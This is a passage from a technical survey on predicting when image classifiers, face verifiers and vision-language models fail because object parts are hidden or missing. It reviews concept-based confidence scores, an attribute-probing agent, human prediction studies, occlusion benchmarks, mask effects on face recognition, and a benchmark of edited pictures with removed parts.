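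A tester could still use the method to find something to forecast. Abid and colleagues applied it to a classifier of 114 skin conditions. The training data for one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, had 259 photographs of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. The classifier mislabelled 24 test photographs of this condition on dark skin, and in 23 of them "dark skin" was among the three concepts that counted most against the correct answer. This suggests forecasting that the classifier will make more errors on dark skin. To score that forecast, the tester would also need the photographs of dark skin that the classifier labels correctly, which an analysis of errors leaves out.

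### Concept scores against plain confidence

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, did compare named features with plain confidence. Their method, ORCA, uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Each class gets a list of $K$ concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. CLIP scores the picture against the concepts of all classes, and ORCA keeps the $K$ highest. In the simpler version, the predicted class is the one with the most concepts among these, and the confidence is

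$$g = \frac{\text{number of the top } K \text{ concepts that belong to the predicted class}}{K}.$$

ORCA's confidence is 1 if the top ten concepts all belong to one class, such as "camel", and low if they come from several classes. In one example, an image of a ship near a road activated "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which belong to cars, but also "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to trucks. Plain confidence in the wrong answer, "automobile", was high, but ORCA's was much lower because the concepts were mixed. A second version of ORCA gives more weight to concepts near the top of the ranking.

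The table compares this weighted version with the highest softmax probability of ordinary CLIP, both using the same vision transformer. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, so lower is better.

| Pictures | ROC area, plain confidence | ROC area, ORCA | Errors accepted, plain confidence | Errors accepted, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
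| CIFAR-10, 10 everyday classes | 0.889 | 0.890 | 58.7% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 everyday classes | 0.812 | 0.834 | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.809 | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT, satellite pictures | 0.764 | 0.776 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| RESISC45, aerial pictures | 0.779 | 0.782 | 80.4% | 76.5% |

The weighted version did better in every row, mostly by a little. The simpler version accepted 69.2% of the errors on ImageNet and 86.3% on RESISC45, where it accepted more than plain confidence did. Even the best method on ImageNet accepted more than two-thirds of the errors.

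The comparison isn't entirely fair either, because ORCA changes the classifier as well as the confidence score. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.2% when it classified by concepts, so the two methods had different errors to detect. DescCLIP is a fairer comparison because it also classifies by concepts, using the average score of each class's concepts, but then uses plain confidence. It had the same accuracy as ORCA and a ROC area of 0.808, against ORCA's 0.809. Nearly all of the gain in ROC area on ImageNet therefore came from classifying by concepts rather than from checking whether the top concepts agreed. The check helped more on EuroSAT, where ORCA had a ROC area of 0.776, against 0.739 for DescCLIP.

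ORCA gives a warning while the network is in use. It needs CLIP's response to the picture in question, so it isn't strictly a forecast. If a camel's hump isn't visible, "humps on back" might drop out of the top concepts. That would lower the confidence, which could be a useful warning but would be a false alarm if CLIP still named the camel correctly. The score for "humps on back" may also come from the desert or the rest of the animal, as happened with the concepts in bottleneck models. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORCA on ordinary pictures, not on pictures with the humps erased.

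### An agent that makes its own test pictures

A program can go beyond correlation if it can make the pictures it needs. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that looks for visual attributes on which a classifier's score depends. It runs on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and works in a loop:

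1. The agent proposes attributes that might matter, generates or edits pictures to vary them, and records the classifier's scores.
2. When the results seem clear, it writes down a conclusion, for example that a teddy-bear classifier prefers bears in educational settings.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator produces them.
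4. If the scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy-bear case, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, which gave the agent a narrower idea to test.

The agent may go through ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

The third step is a small forecast because the agent commits to it before the classifier processes the pictures. The researchers scored the agent's conclusions in the same way with 20 new pictures. The predictiveness score is the share of these pictures that the classifier scored on the predicted side of a threshold.

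A fair test requires classifiers whose dependences are known, so researchers built 130 of them, each by joining two existing networks, one that detects an object and one that checks for an attribute. If the object is present but the attribute is missing, the combined system lowers its score. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

SAIA's descriptions became more predictive from round to round and approached the predictiveness of the true description. They also beat three alternatives: a summary of the highest-scoring pictures, a similar agent that doesn't check its conclusions, and the best of ten such agents. The advantage was modest when another language model, GPT-4, judged which description was closer to the truth. On the classifiers with strong dependences, GPT-4 chose SAIA's in 59 to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

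The planted attributes are the gender or age of a person in the picture, and the object's colour, material, setting or state. None is a part of an object in the usual sense, though the flowers in a vase probably come closest. The results therefore don't show whether such an agent could discover that a classifier needs a dog's nose. Missing parts may also be harder to test this way. Under the instructions for SAIA's editing tool, the agent should avoid requests such as "remove" and ask for a replacement instead, so the agent has no dependable way to make a picture of a dog with no nose.

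Ten additional classifiers each depended on two attributes. Five gave a full score only when both were present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of the five. The other five gave a full score if either attribute was present, and SAIA found both in only one. The researchers suggest that the agent stops looking once it has found one attribute. An agent's report that a classifier depends on one feature therefore doesn't rule out a redundant feature that could replace it. SAIA uses a language model from 2024, and agents with stronger models may do better.

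SAIA also examined two widely used networks and concluded that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. The researchers checked five such conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute in question.

| Average score with / without the attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
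| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The direction was right in all five cases, but the size of the difference was unreliable. In real photographs, the difference almost vanished for wine glasses and doubled for pedestrians. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are. The table gives only scores, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector would miss.

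### What people can predict

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers, in experiments with 1,150 participants. Participants first studied pictures together with the classifier's answers. Some also saw heat maps, while a baseline group did not. Everyone then predicted which of two answers the classifier would give to new pictures, without any heat maps, so they could only succeed by learning a rule that carried over to those pictures. The experiment had three sessions.

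The researchers used three sets of pictures. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second showed leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart. The third came from ImageNet, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the pictures. A heat-map method's usefulness is participants' accuracy with it divided by the baseline group's accuracy, combined over the sessions, so a score of 1 means the method did not help.

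Heat maps helped with huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM reached 1.34. They helped less with the leaves, where the best methods reached 1.13. On ImageNet, which is the case most like forecasting errors, the six methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00, so none of them helped overall. A heat map that highlights the snow reveals a simple rule, but a highlighted region of an ordinary photograph doesn't show what about that region misled the network.

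Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of a heat map's faithfulness, such as how much removing the highlighted pixels lowers the classifier's score, did not predict whether the map would help people. A method can therefore do well in removal tests without helping people make forecasts.

Two other studies asked people about the effect of covering or removing something. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a different place, and asked which copy activated a particular unit in the network more. To help them choose, some participants saw synthetic images designed to excite the unit as strongly as possible, others saw photographs that excite it, and a control group saw neither.

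People chose correctly 68% of the time with the synthetic images, 66 to 67% with the alternatives and 60% with no help. The two lead researchers also took the test and did about equally well with each kind of image. The task was easier than most real forecasts because one square was placed where it lowered the unit's activity the most and the other where it lowered it the least. The task also tested predictions about a single unit, which may have little effect on the label, just as many of AlexNet's filters had little effect.

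*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing forecasts of flips. It used a network that answers questions about pictures, such as "What sport is being played?". Participants saw the picture, the question and the network's answer, and then a copy of the picture in which an inpainting program had erased a region. They then predicted whether the network would change its answer. Some had first seen how erasing two other regions of the same picture affected the answer.

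The researchers averaged people's accuracy on changed and unchanged answers, so that always predicting "no change" would score 50%. Participants scored 61.3% without the examples and 67.0% with them. The examples raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points for regions that people pay little or moderate attention to, but by only 3 points for the region they pay most attention to. People may already expect an answer to change when the most obvious region disappears.

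The table includes the best result from a second task, in which participants predicted whether the network would answer the same question correctly for a different picture. The rows for Colin and colleagues show results from the last session, with Grad-CAM as the help. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Study | What people predicted | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | "Husky" or "wolf" | 62.9% | 84.1% |
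| Colin and colleagues | Which of two kinds of leaf | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Colin and colleagues | Which of two ImageNet classes, with half the pictures mislabelled | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Which covered copy leaves a unit more active | 60% | 68% |
| Alipour and colleagues | Whether erasing a region changes the answer | 61.3% | 67.0% |
| Alipour and colleagues | Whether the answer for a new picture is right | 58.0% | 64.9% |

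The best group in the last row had seen the network's answers for two other real pictures. They recognised 86% of its correct answers but only 44% of its wrong ones, slightly fewer than the 46% recognised by the group with no examples. Their improvement came mostly from trusting the network more. A group that had seen edited copies, with the erased regions chosen by human attention, recognised 54% of the wrong answers. This group's average was slightly lower, at 63.8%, but they would be more useful for finding errors.

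Across these studies, people did best when they could learn a simple rule or had seen closely related cases. The earlier user studies fit this pattern. Participants reached 86% accuracy with the graph of sufficient sets but barely beat guessing when they judged the model from a single IsoPartFormer explanation.

### Objects that really are half hidden

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Image Recognition Under Occlusion dataset (IRUO), which tests recognition of partly hidden objects in everyday scenes. Its pictures are video frames of 23 classes, mostly animals, divided into three levels: fully visible, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. The researchers trained each network further on fully visible objects only, then tested it on all three levels. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a smaller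 set of 552, which excluded blurred and very small ones.

| Accuracy on the smaller set | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, a transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt-50, convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16, older convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
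| CompositionalNet, designed for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The rows for Swin and DeiT show the versions that did best on heavily hidden objects. Swin came within 3 points of people at every level. Each level has 184 pictures, so the gap on heavily hidden objects is about five pictures and could be due to chance. The researchers left out the two people who did worst, which raises the human average a little. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current networks compare with people.

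Subtracting 31 points from a network's accuracy on fully visible objects gives a surprisingly good forecast of its accuracy on objects more than half hidden. On the full test set of about 26,000 pictures, all 14 versions of the networks lost between 29 and 35 points, so the forecast would have come within 4 points every time. The figure of 31 was chosen in hindsight from the same data, so the forecast would need a test on new networks. Kassaw and colleagues similarly conclude that accuracy on visible objects predicts the networks' ranking well. Subtracting a fixed number uses no knowledge of parts and does not show which pictures a network will get wrong.

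Occlusion causes only part of the loss. In the smaller set, which leaves out the blurred and tiny pictures, the best version of Swin lost 17 points instead of 30. Half-hidden objects may also be more likely to be far away, moving or in a crowd.

The researchers also covered the visible objects with boxes, noise, textures and pasted objects. They conclude that these artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones for ranking networks. However, their statistical test only rules out that the rankings are random, and one pair of networks is a striking exception. On objects up to half hidden by real occluders, a ViT scored 65.9% and a ResNet-50 scored 65.1%. With black boxes, the ViT fell to 36.7%, while the ResNet-50 reached 75.5%. A tester using black boxes would therefore have wrongly forecast a large difference between these two networks under real occlusion.

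IRUO records how much of an object is hidden but not which part, so it can't show whether knowing the part would improve a forecast. Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016), in *'Part'ly first among equals*, by contrast, revealed parts one at a time, in order of how much people look at them. They used the results to rank four classifiers, not to forecast errors.

The shape of the occluder matters as well as the area it hides. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanting lines that hid the same share of the object, and asked five more people to label 250 of these pictures. At the highest level of occlusion, 70 to 90% of the object, Swin did almost as well as people with solid boxes but fell roughly 9 points further behind with grids and lines. In a second experiment, which scattered small squares over the object, squares of 4 pixels or less lowered Swin's performance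 relative to people's more than squares of 8 pixels or more did. They suggest that small occluders spoil many of the patches a transformer divides the picture into, whereas large ones cover some patches completely and leave others intact. Forecasting errors for a dog behind a wire fence therefore requires measurements with a fence, even if a box would hide just as much of the dog.

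## Face recognition with the nose and mouth covered

During the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of people wore masks over the mouth, chin and usually most of the nose. Face recognition systems built for bare faces had to work without those parts. Tests of these systems show how hiding known parts affects error rates, and they used far more pictures than the studies of dogs and birds.

### Two photographs and a threshold

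A face verifier checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example a traveller's passport photograph and a new picture taken at a border. The verifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template, calculates a similarity score for the two templates, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold $T$.

A verifier doesn't choose from a list of classes, so it can't give a wrong class label. Its errors are false non-matches, in which it rejects two photographs of one person, and false matches, in which it accepts photographs of two different people. If $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ are the scores of pairs that show one person and $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ are the scores of pairs that show two, the error rates are

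$$\mathrm{FNMR}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[u_i < T], \qquad \mathrm{FMR}(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[v_j \ge T].$$

A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other.

For two photographs of the same person, the similarity score minus the threshold works like a classifier's margin. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and a mask lowers every score by 0.15, a traveller whose bare face scores 0.80 still passes with 0.65, but one who scores 0.62 fails with 0.47. For photographs of two different people, the same drop makes a false match less likely.

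### Masks drawn on five million photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of about a million people. The algorithms compared 5.2 million webcam photographs of travellers entering the United States with good, unmasked reference portraits from applications for immigration benefits. A program located each traveller's features and drew a plain mask over the lower face. Each algorithm used the same threshold throughout, at which it falsely matched 1 in 100,000 pairs of unmasked photographs of different people.

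Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers with their own portraits. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, the best failed for about 5%. Some algorithms that had failed for less than 1% of bare faces failed for 20 to 50% of masked ones. False matches became slightly rarer, as one would expect if masks lower most similarity scores.

The table shows false non-match rates for five of the algorithms with a wide, light-blue mask.

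| Developer | No mask | Mask below the nose | Typical mask | Mask up to near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 20.3% |
| Canon (Beijing) | 2.5% | 7.6% | 16.7% | – |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

Accuracy on bare faces predicted accuracy on masked ones poorly. Deepglint's and Dahua's algorithms were almost equally accurate without masks, but with a typical mask Dahua's error rate was more than seven times Deepglint's. Canon's algorithm made over six times as many errors as Dahua's on bare faces but slightly fewer on masked ones. In IRUO, subtracting a fixed number from each network's normal accuracy predicted its accuracy on half-hidden animals and objects well. No such rule would work here, because a typical mask multiplied the error rate by 6 for Deepglint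 and by 58 for Idemia.

Masks caused more errors when they covered the nose. For the median algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, a typical mask by 25 and a mask reaching almost to the eyes by 36. But higher masks also hide more of the face, and the test had no control that covered an equal area elsewhere, such as the forehead, so it can't show how much of the increase came from hiding the nose in particular. Wide masks caused about twice as many false non-matches as round ones, which left more of the cheeks visible.

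Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones. Both colours hid the same parts of the same photographs, so this difference is a form of missingness bias. Changing a typical mask from light blue to black raised Idemia's error rate from 64.7% to 74.0% but lowered Dahua's from 17.8% to 11.9%. Ngan and colleagues don't know why colour matters.

Some of the false non-matches happened before any comparison, because the algorithm failed to find a face in the masked picture or rejected the picture. A forecast based only on how much the nose and mouth add to the similarity score would miss these failures. A traveller who is not matched can normally try again with a better pose, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm consistently fails on masks.

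The test measured errors from missing parts, but it didn't test whether those errors could be predicted from how much each algorithm depended on the nose or mouth, because nobody had first measured that dependence. Such measurements might have predicted the difference between Deepglint and Dahua.

### Did digital masks predict errors with real ones?

Real masks can affect the camera, but digital masks can't because they are added to finished photographs. A dark real mask may lead the camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, and a real mask of any shade may disrupt focusing. Real masks also have folds, textures and shadows, and they don't always fit.

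The most direct comparison uses videos that 48 people filmed of themselves at home on three days, with and without their own masks. Researchers also drew NIST-style masks on the unmasked faces. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (Fu, Kirchbuchner and Damer, 2021) reports results for ArcFace, a widely used academic network, and for a commercial system from Neurotechnology. In *Masked Face Recognition* (Damer, Boutros and colleagues, 2021), 12 people with experience developing biometric systems rated the same kinds of pairs of face images from 0 (certainly different people) to 10 (certainly the same person).

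The table gives equal error rates. This is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

| Equal error rate | No mask | Digital mask | Real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Commercial system | 0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| People, tightly cropped faces | 0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| People, slightly wider crop | 0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Tests with digital masks correctly predicted that real masks would cause errors and that ArcFace would be affected more than the commercial system, but they underestimated the size of the effect. Real masks caused 2.4 times as many errors as digital ones for ArcFace and 1.7 times as many for the commercial system. The error rates here are far below NIST's, partly because the threshold is much more lenient. It allows about one false match in 100, compared with one in 100,000 for NIST.

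The exact ratios are uncertain. With only 48 people, a few difficult faces can change the result, and the many frames from each video add little information because they are nearly identical. The real masks also appear in separate videos, so lighting and pose may differ too. But a later study found a difference in the same direction. *Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reports that both people and algorithms matched faces less accurately with real masks than with superimposed ones.

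Fu and colleagues also tested programs that rate how useful a single photograph is for recognition. Such a rating could help predict errors, since it doesn't require a second photograph. One of the programs, MagFace, gave bare faces an average rating of 28.9, faces with digitally added masks 24.2 and faces with real masks 23.9. The ratings were clearly lower for masked faces but almost the same for both kinds of mask, even though ArcFace made more than twice as many errors with the real ones.

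The US Department of Homeland Security tested complete systems, including cameras, at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*, 582 volunteers tried 60 combinations of camera system and matching algorithm. Defense Daily reports that the median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them. The best reached almost 100% without masks and 96% with them.

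The rally's figures can't be compared directly with NIST's, because the rally measured how often a system captured a usable picture and identified the person, whereas NIST compared pairs of existing photographs. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* describes how a bright white mask against darker skin disrupts the contrast around the face. At the rally, errors for darker-skinned volunteers arose both in taking the picture and in matching it. Drawing digital masks on existing photographs would have missed the errors in taking the picture. Masks widened racial disparities even in the better systems, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021).

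### Finding the region that changed an identity

A mask hides several features at once, but Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, altered one region at a time to test whether heat maps can find the region responsible for a changed identity. They used an inpainting program to redraw eight regions separately in 561 photographs of 95 people, including the nose, the mouth, each eye and the eyebrows. Each redrawn face, or doppelganger, is meant to pass for another person while differing from the original only in that region.

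The researchers call their test the inpainting game. It works as follows:

1. The explanation method receives a photograph of a person, a second photograph of the same person, and a doppelganger made from the second photograph by redrawing, for example, the nose.
2. It produces a heat map of the first photograph, marking the pixels that make it resemble the real person more than the doppelganger.
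3. The researchers replace the marked pixels with those from a hidden copy of the first photograph, in which the nose has also changed.
4. If the network now matches the blended picture to the doppelganger, the method has found enough of the right region.

A method could win by marking the whole face, so the researchers also count false alarms, the share of unaltered pixels that it marks.

Let $p$, $m$ and $n$ be the templates of the first photograph, the second photograph and the doppelganger. The network prefers the real person as long as

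$$\lVert p - n\rVert^2 - \lVert p - m\rVert^2 > 0.$$

This difference serves as the margin, and the identity flips when it falls below zero. Williford and colleagues introduced two methods for finding the pixels responsible for the difference. DISE hides two small patches of the face at a time and records how the comparison changes. Subtree EBP finds the internal units with the most influence on the comparison and traces their activity back to the pixels. The table shows how often these methods and an older one flipped the identity on a ResNet-101 network.

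| Identities flipped | All regions, 5% false alarms | All regions, 1% false alarms | Nose, 1% false alarms | Eyebrows, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 81.6% | 43.8% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Subtree EBP | 79.2% | 27.4% | 74.0% | 6.5% |
| Excitation backprop (older) | 62.6% | 14.3% | 20.8% | 1.0% |

Subtree EBP was slightly better than DISE at finding the nose but almost useless for eyebrows at the stricter setting. The researchers explain that subtree EBP can't locate a region more precisely than the network represents it, and this network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes. DISE doesn't have this limitation because it hides pixels directly.

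The game doesn't test forecasts of errors, because it includes only alterations that the network recognises as a new identity. For ResNet-101, 543 of the 3,648 sets of pictures passed this filter, as most of the redrawn faces were still too similar to the originals. The game therefore never includes cases where changing the nose makes no difference, which a forecaster would face constantly. It also replaces the nose with a different one rather than hiding or removing it.

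### Faces without eyebrows

The features people rely on to recognise a face may differ from the ones they would name as most important. Sadr, Jarudi and Sinha (2003), in *The role of eyebrows in face recognition*, removed either the eyes or the eyebrows from pictures of famous faces. Removing either made the faces harder to recognise, but the effect was significantly larger for the eyebrows. A forecast that ranked features by apparent importance would probably have put the eyes first.

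The result may not apply to eyebrows that are hidden rather than absent. In *The role of eyebrows in identifying faces with sunglasses* (Or, Ang and colleagues, 2026), people studied 21 faces and then tried to pick them out from 42. Some faces had small sunglasses that left the eyebrows visible, and others had large ones that hid them. Both sizes made recognition worse, and leaving the eyebrows visible didn't help significantly. One possible explanation is that bare skin in place of eyebrows makes a famous person look like somebody else, while sunglasses only hide information. But the studies also differ in that one used famous faces and the other used recently studied ones, so they don't settle the question, and neither shows what a neural network depends on.

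### When developers train for the missing part

Developers responded to masks within months. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 65 algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020. NIST didn't know which of them were designed for masks, but some developers cut their false non-match rates on masked faces up to tenfold. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) shows one developer's rate falling from 43% to 5% by July. A forecast based on that developer's older algorithm would have predicted almost nine times as many errors as the newer one made.

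The industry as a whole changed more slowly. The median error rate with masks fell by only about 25%, so an old forecast would have been much less wrong for a typical algorithm than for one whose developer had adapted. The relative difficulty of the masks also stayed the same.

| Effect on false non-matches | Before mid-March 2020 | After mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask below the nose, compared with no mask | 10 times | 6 times |
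| Typical mask, compared with no mask | 25 times | 20 times |
| Mask up to near the eyes, compared with no mask | 36 times | 30 times |
| Wide mask, compared with round mask | 2 times | 1.5 times |

A forecast that higher and wider masks cause more errors would have remained correct, while its numbers needed updating.

By December 2023, the lowest false non-match rate in NIST's continuing test was 0.60% with digital masks and 0.13% without masks. These figures come from *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies. Neurotechnology's own algorithm had a rate of 0.75% with masks, compared with 34.5% for the version that NIST tested in early 2020 with a typical mask. The summary gives a false match rate ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports, which would make the improvement even larger, but it omits the mask shape and height.

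Results with real masks also improved, though the evidence is weaker. At the 2021 rally, 601 people tried 50 combinations of camera system and algorithm. On average, these identified 86% of people with masks and 95% without, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. A year earlier, the median with masks was 77%, but the systems and volunteers were different, and an average isn't directly comparable with a median.

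Retraining can change which parts a network needs, as well as how many errors it makes. Ngan and colleagues outline a system that detects a mask and then compares only the region around the eyes. With such a system, covering a masked person's mouth would have little effect, but sunglasses might cause more errors than before. NIST didn't test faces with covered eyes, so we can't tell from its results whether adapted algorithms gained this weakness.

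The error rates also depend on whether the reference photograph shows a mask. When both photographs showed one, many algorithms made fewer false non-matches than when only one did, but at the same threshold most made 10 to 100 times as many false matches. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant. A tester who predicted only how many genuine travellers a system would reject would have missed the large increase in the risk of accepting the wrong person.

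## Vision-language models and parts that are not there

When an object is missing a part, a classifier may give the wrong label, while a vision-language model may give the right label but report that the part is there. For example, it may correctly identify a bicycle in a photograph but answer that the handlebar is clearly visible when it is missing. An inspector checking whether a saw still has its guard needs a correct answer about the part, and a test of labels alone would not reveal an error in that answer.

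A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into tokens, and the language model computes an answer from these and the words of the question. The model has learned in training that bicycles have handlebars, so once the frame and wheels identify a bicycle, it can output "yes" when asked if there is a handlebar, with no evidence from the place where the handlebar should be. Concept bottleneck models made a similar mistake when they predicted the colour of a covered tail from the rest of the bird.

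### 452 pictures with one part removed

Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens with *MissingBench-Verified*, a set of 452 edited pictures made from 175 photographs on Wikimedia Commons. Each edit removes one part that the object can't work without, such as the spout of a kettle or the vertical stabiliser of an aircraft. They used 98 of the photographs several times, removing a different part each time. The set covers 387 different part names. They made 64% of the edits with the image editor Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser.

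They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each request contained only one picture, so a model could not compare the edited copy with the original. The originals served as a control, since a model that didn't know the part's name or couldn't see the part would fail on those too.

Three people answered the same question about every edited picture and its original, in shuffled order and without knowing which ones were edited. Their answers were correct for 98% of the edited pictures and all of the originals. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which edits were good enough to keep, and sent 21 items back for re-editing. Traces of editing may also have helped people, who rated them at 2.8 for the edited pictures and 1.4 for the originals on a scale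 from 1 to 5.

The last two columns of the table show the results when the researchers added a message that an object detector had not found the part.

| | Originals correct | "Not visible" on edited pictures | With report before the question | With report after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
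| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | – | – |

The two models that did best on the originals, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both failed to report more than half of the missing parts. High accuracy on complete objects is weak evidence that a model checks for the part, because a model that always answered "clearly visible" would get every original right. When they were wrong, all nine models answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

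The models tended to make errors on the same pictures. All nine failed to notice that the part was missing in 73 items, and all nine noticed in 72. If their errors had been independent, at the rates in the table, the expected number of items of each kind would be less than one. Something about the part or the photograph therefore makes an absence hard to detect, and a tester could use one model's misses to help predict another's.

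Individual answers are less predictable than these totals. When the researchers repeated the question, no model's rate moved by more than 4 percentage points, but between 5% and 23% of the answers switched between "not visible" and one of the other two. Testers should therefore ask a vision-language model several times and forecast a probability, which they don't need to do with an ordinary classifier.

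The models might have reported a removed part because the question named it. To check this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a question that named no parts. The models left the removed part off the list for 51 to 80% of the edited pictures, but they also left out 10 to 14% of the parts that were present. Subtracting these ordinary omissions leaves 40 to 67%, with the five models in the same order as before. The wording of the question is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

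### A detector's report

The detector's report was a fixed text that named the part and gave a confidence of 0.03 that it was there. The report raised the average rate of correct "not visible" answers from 51% to 58% when it was placed before the question, and to 66% when it was placed after the model's first answer. Even with the later placement, 44 to 85% of each model's initial errors remained.

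The timing may not explain the difference, because the later request also quoted the model's first answer and asked it to reconsider. The models may also have improved without examining the pictures more carefully. The researchers sent the report only with edited pictures, for which it was true, so a model could improve just by accepting it. Sending the same report with the original pictures would show how often a false report makes a model answer that a part is missing when it is present.

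Real detectors would also give much worse reports. Luo and colleagues tested three detectors that search a picture for whatever is described in a text prompt. The best of them, OWLv2, separated originals from edited copies with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.64. At its usual threshold, it still reported the removed part in 74% of the edited pictures.

### Is the absence represented inside the model?

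A model may fail to report a missing part because its internal activity contains no sign of the absence, or because that sign doesn't affect its answer. Luo and colleagues looked for a sign in Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The model answered "not visible" for only 29% of the edited pictures. Yet a linear classifier trained on its activity at the end of the question separated edited pictures from originals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer onwards. The model's own answers, when it had to reply without reasoning first, separated them with an area of 0.82.

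This would fit a model that represents the absence but fails to use it, but the classifier may be detecting traces of the edit. Its score of 0.87 after just the first layer suggests that it is, as does the earlier comparison with a distant control box. A fairer test would be to train the classifier to distinguish pictures that lack the part from pictures in which the same editor erased a piece of background.

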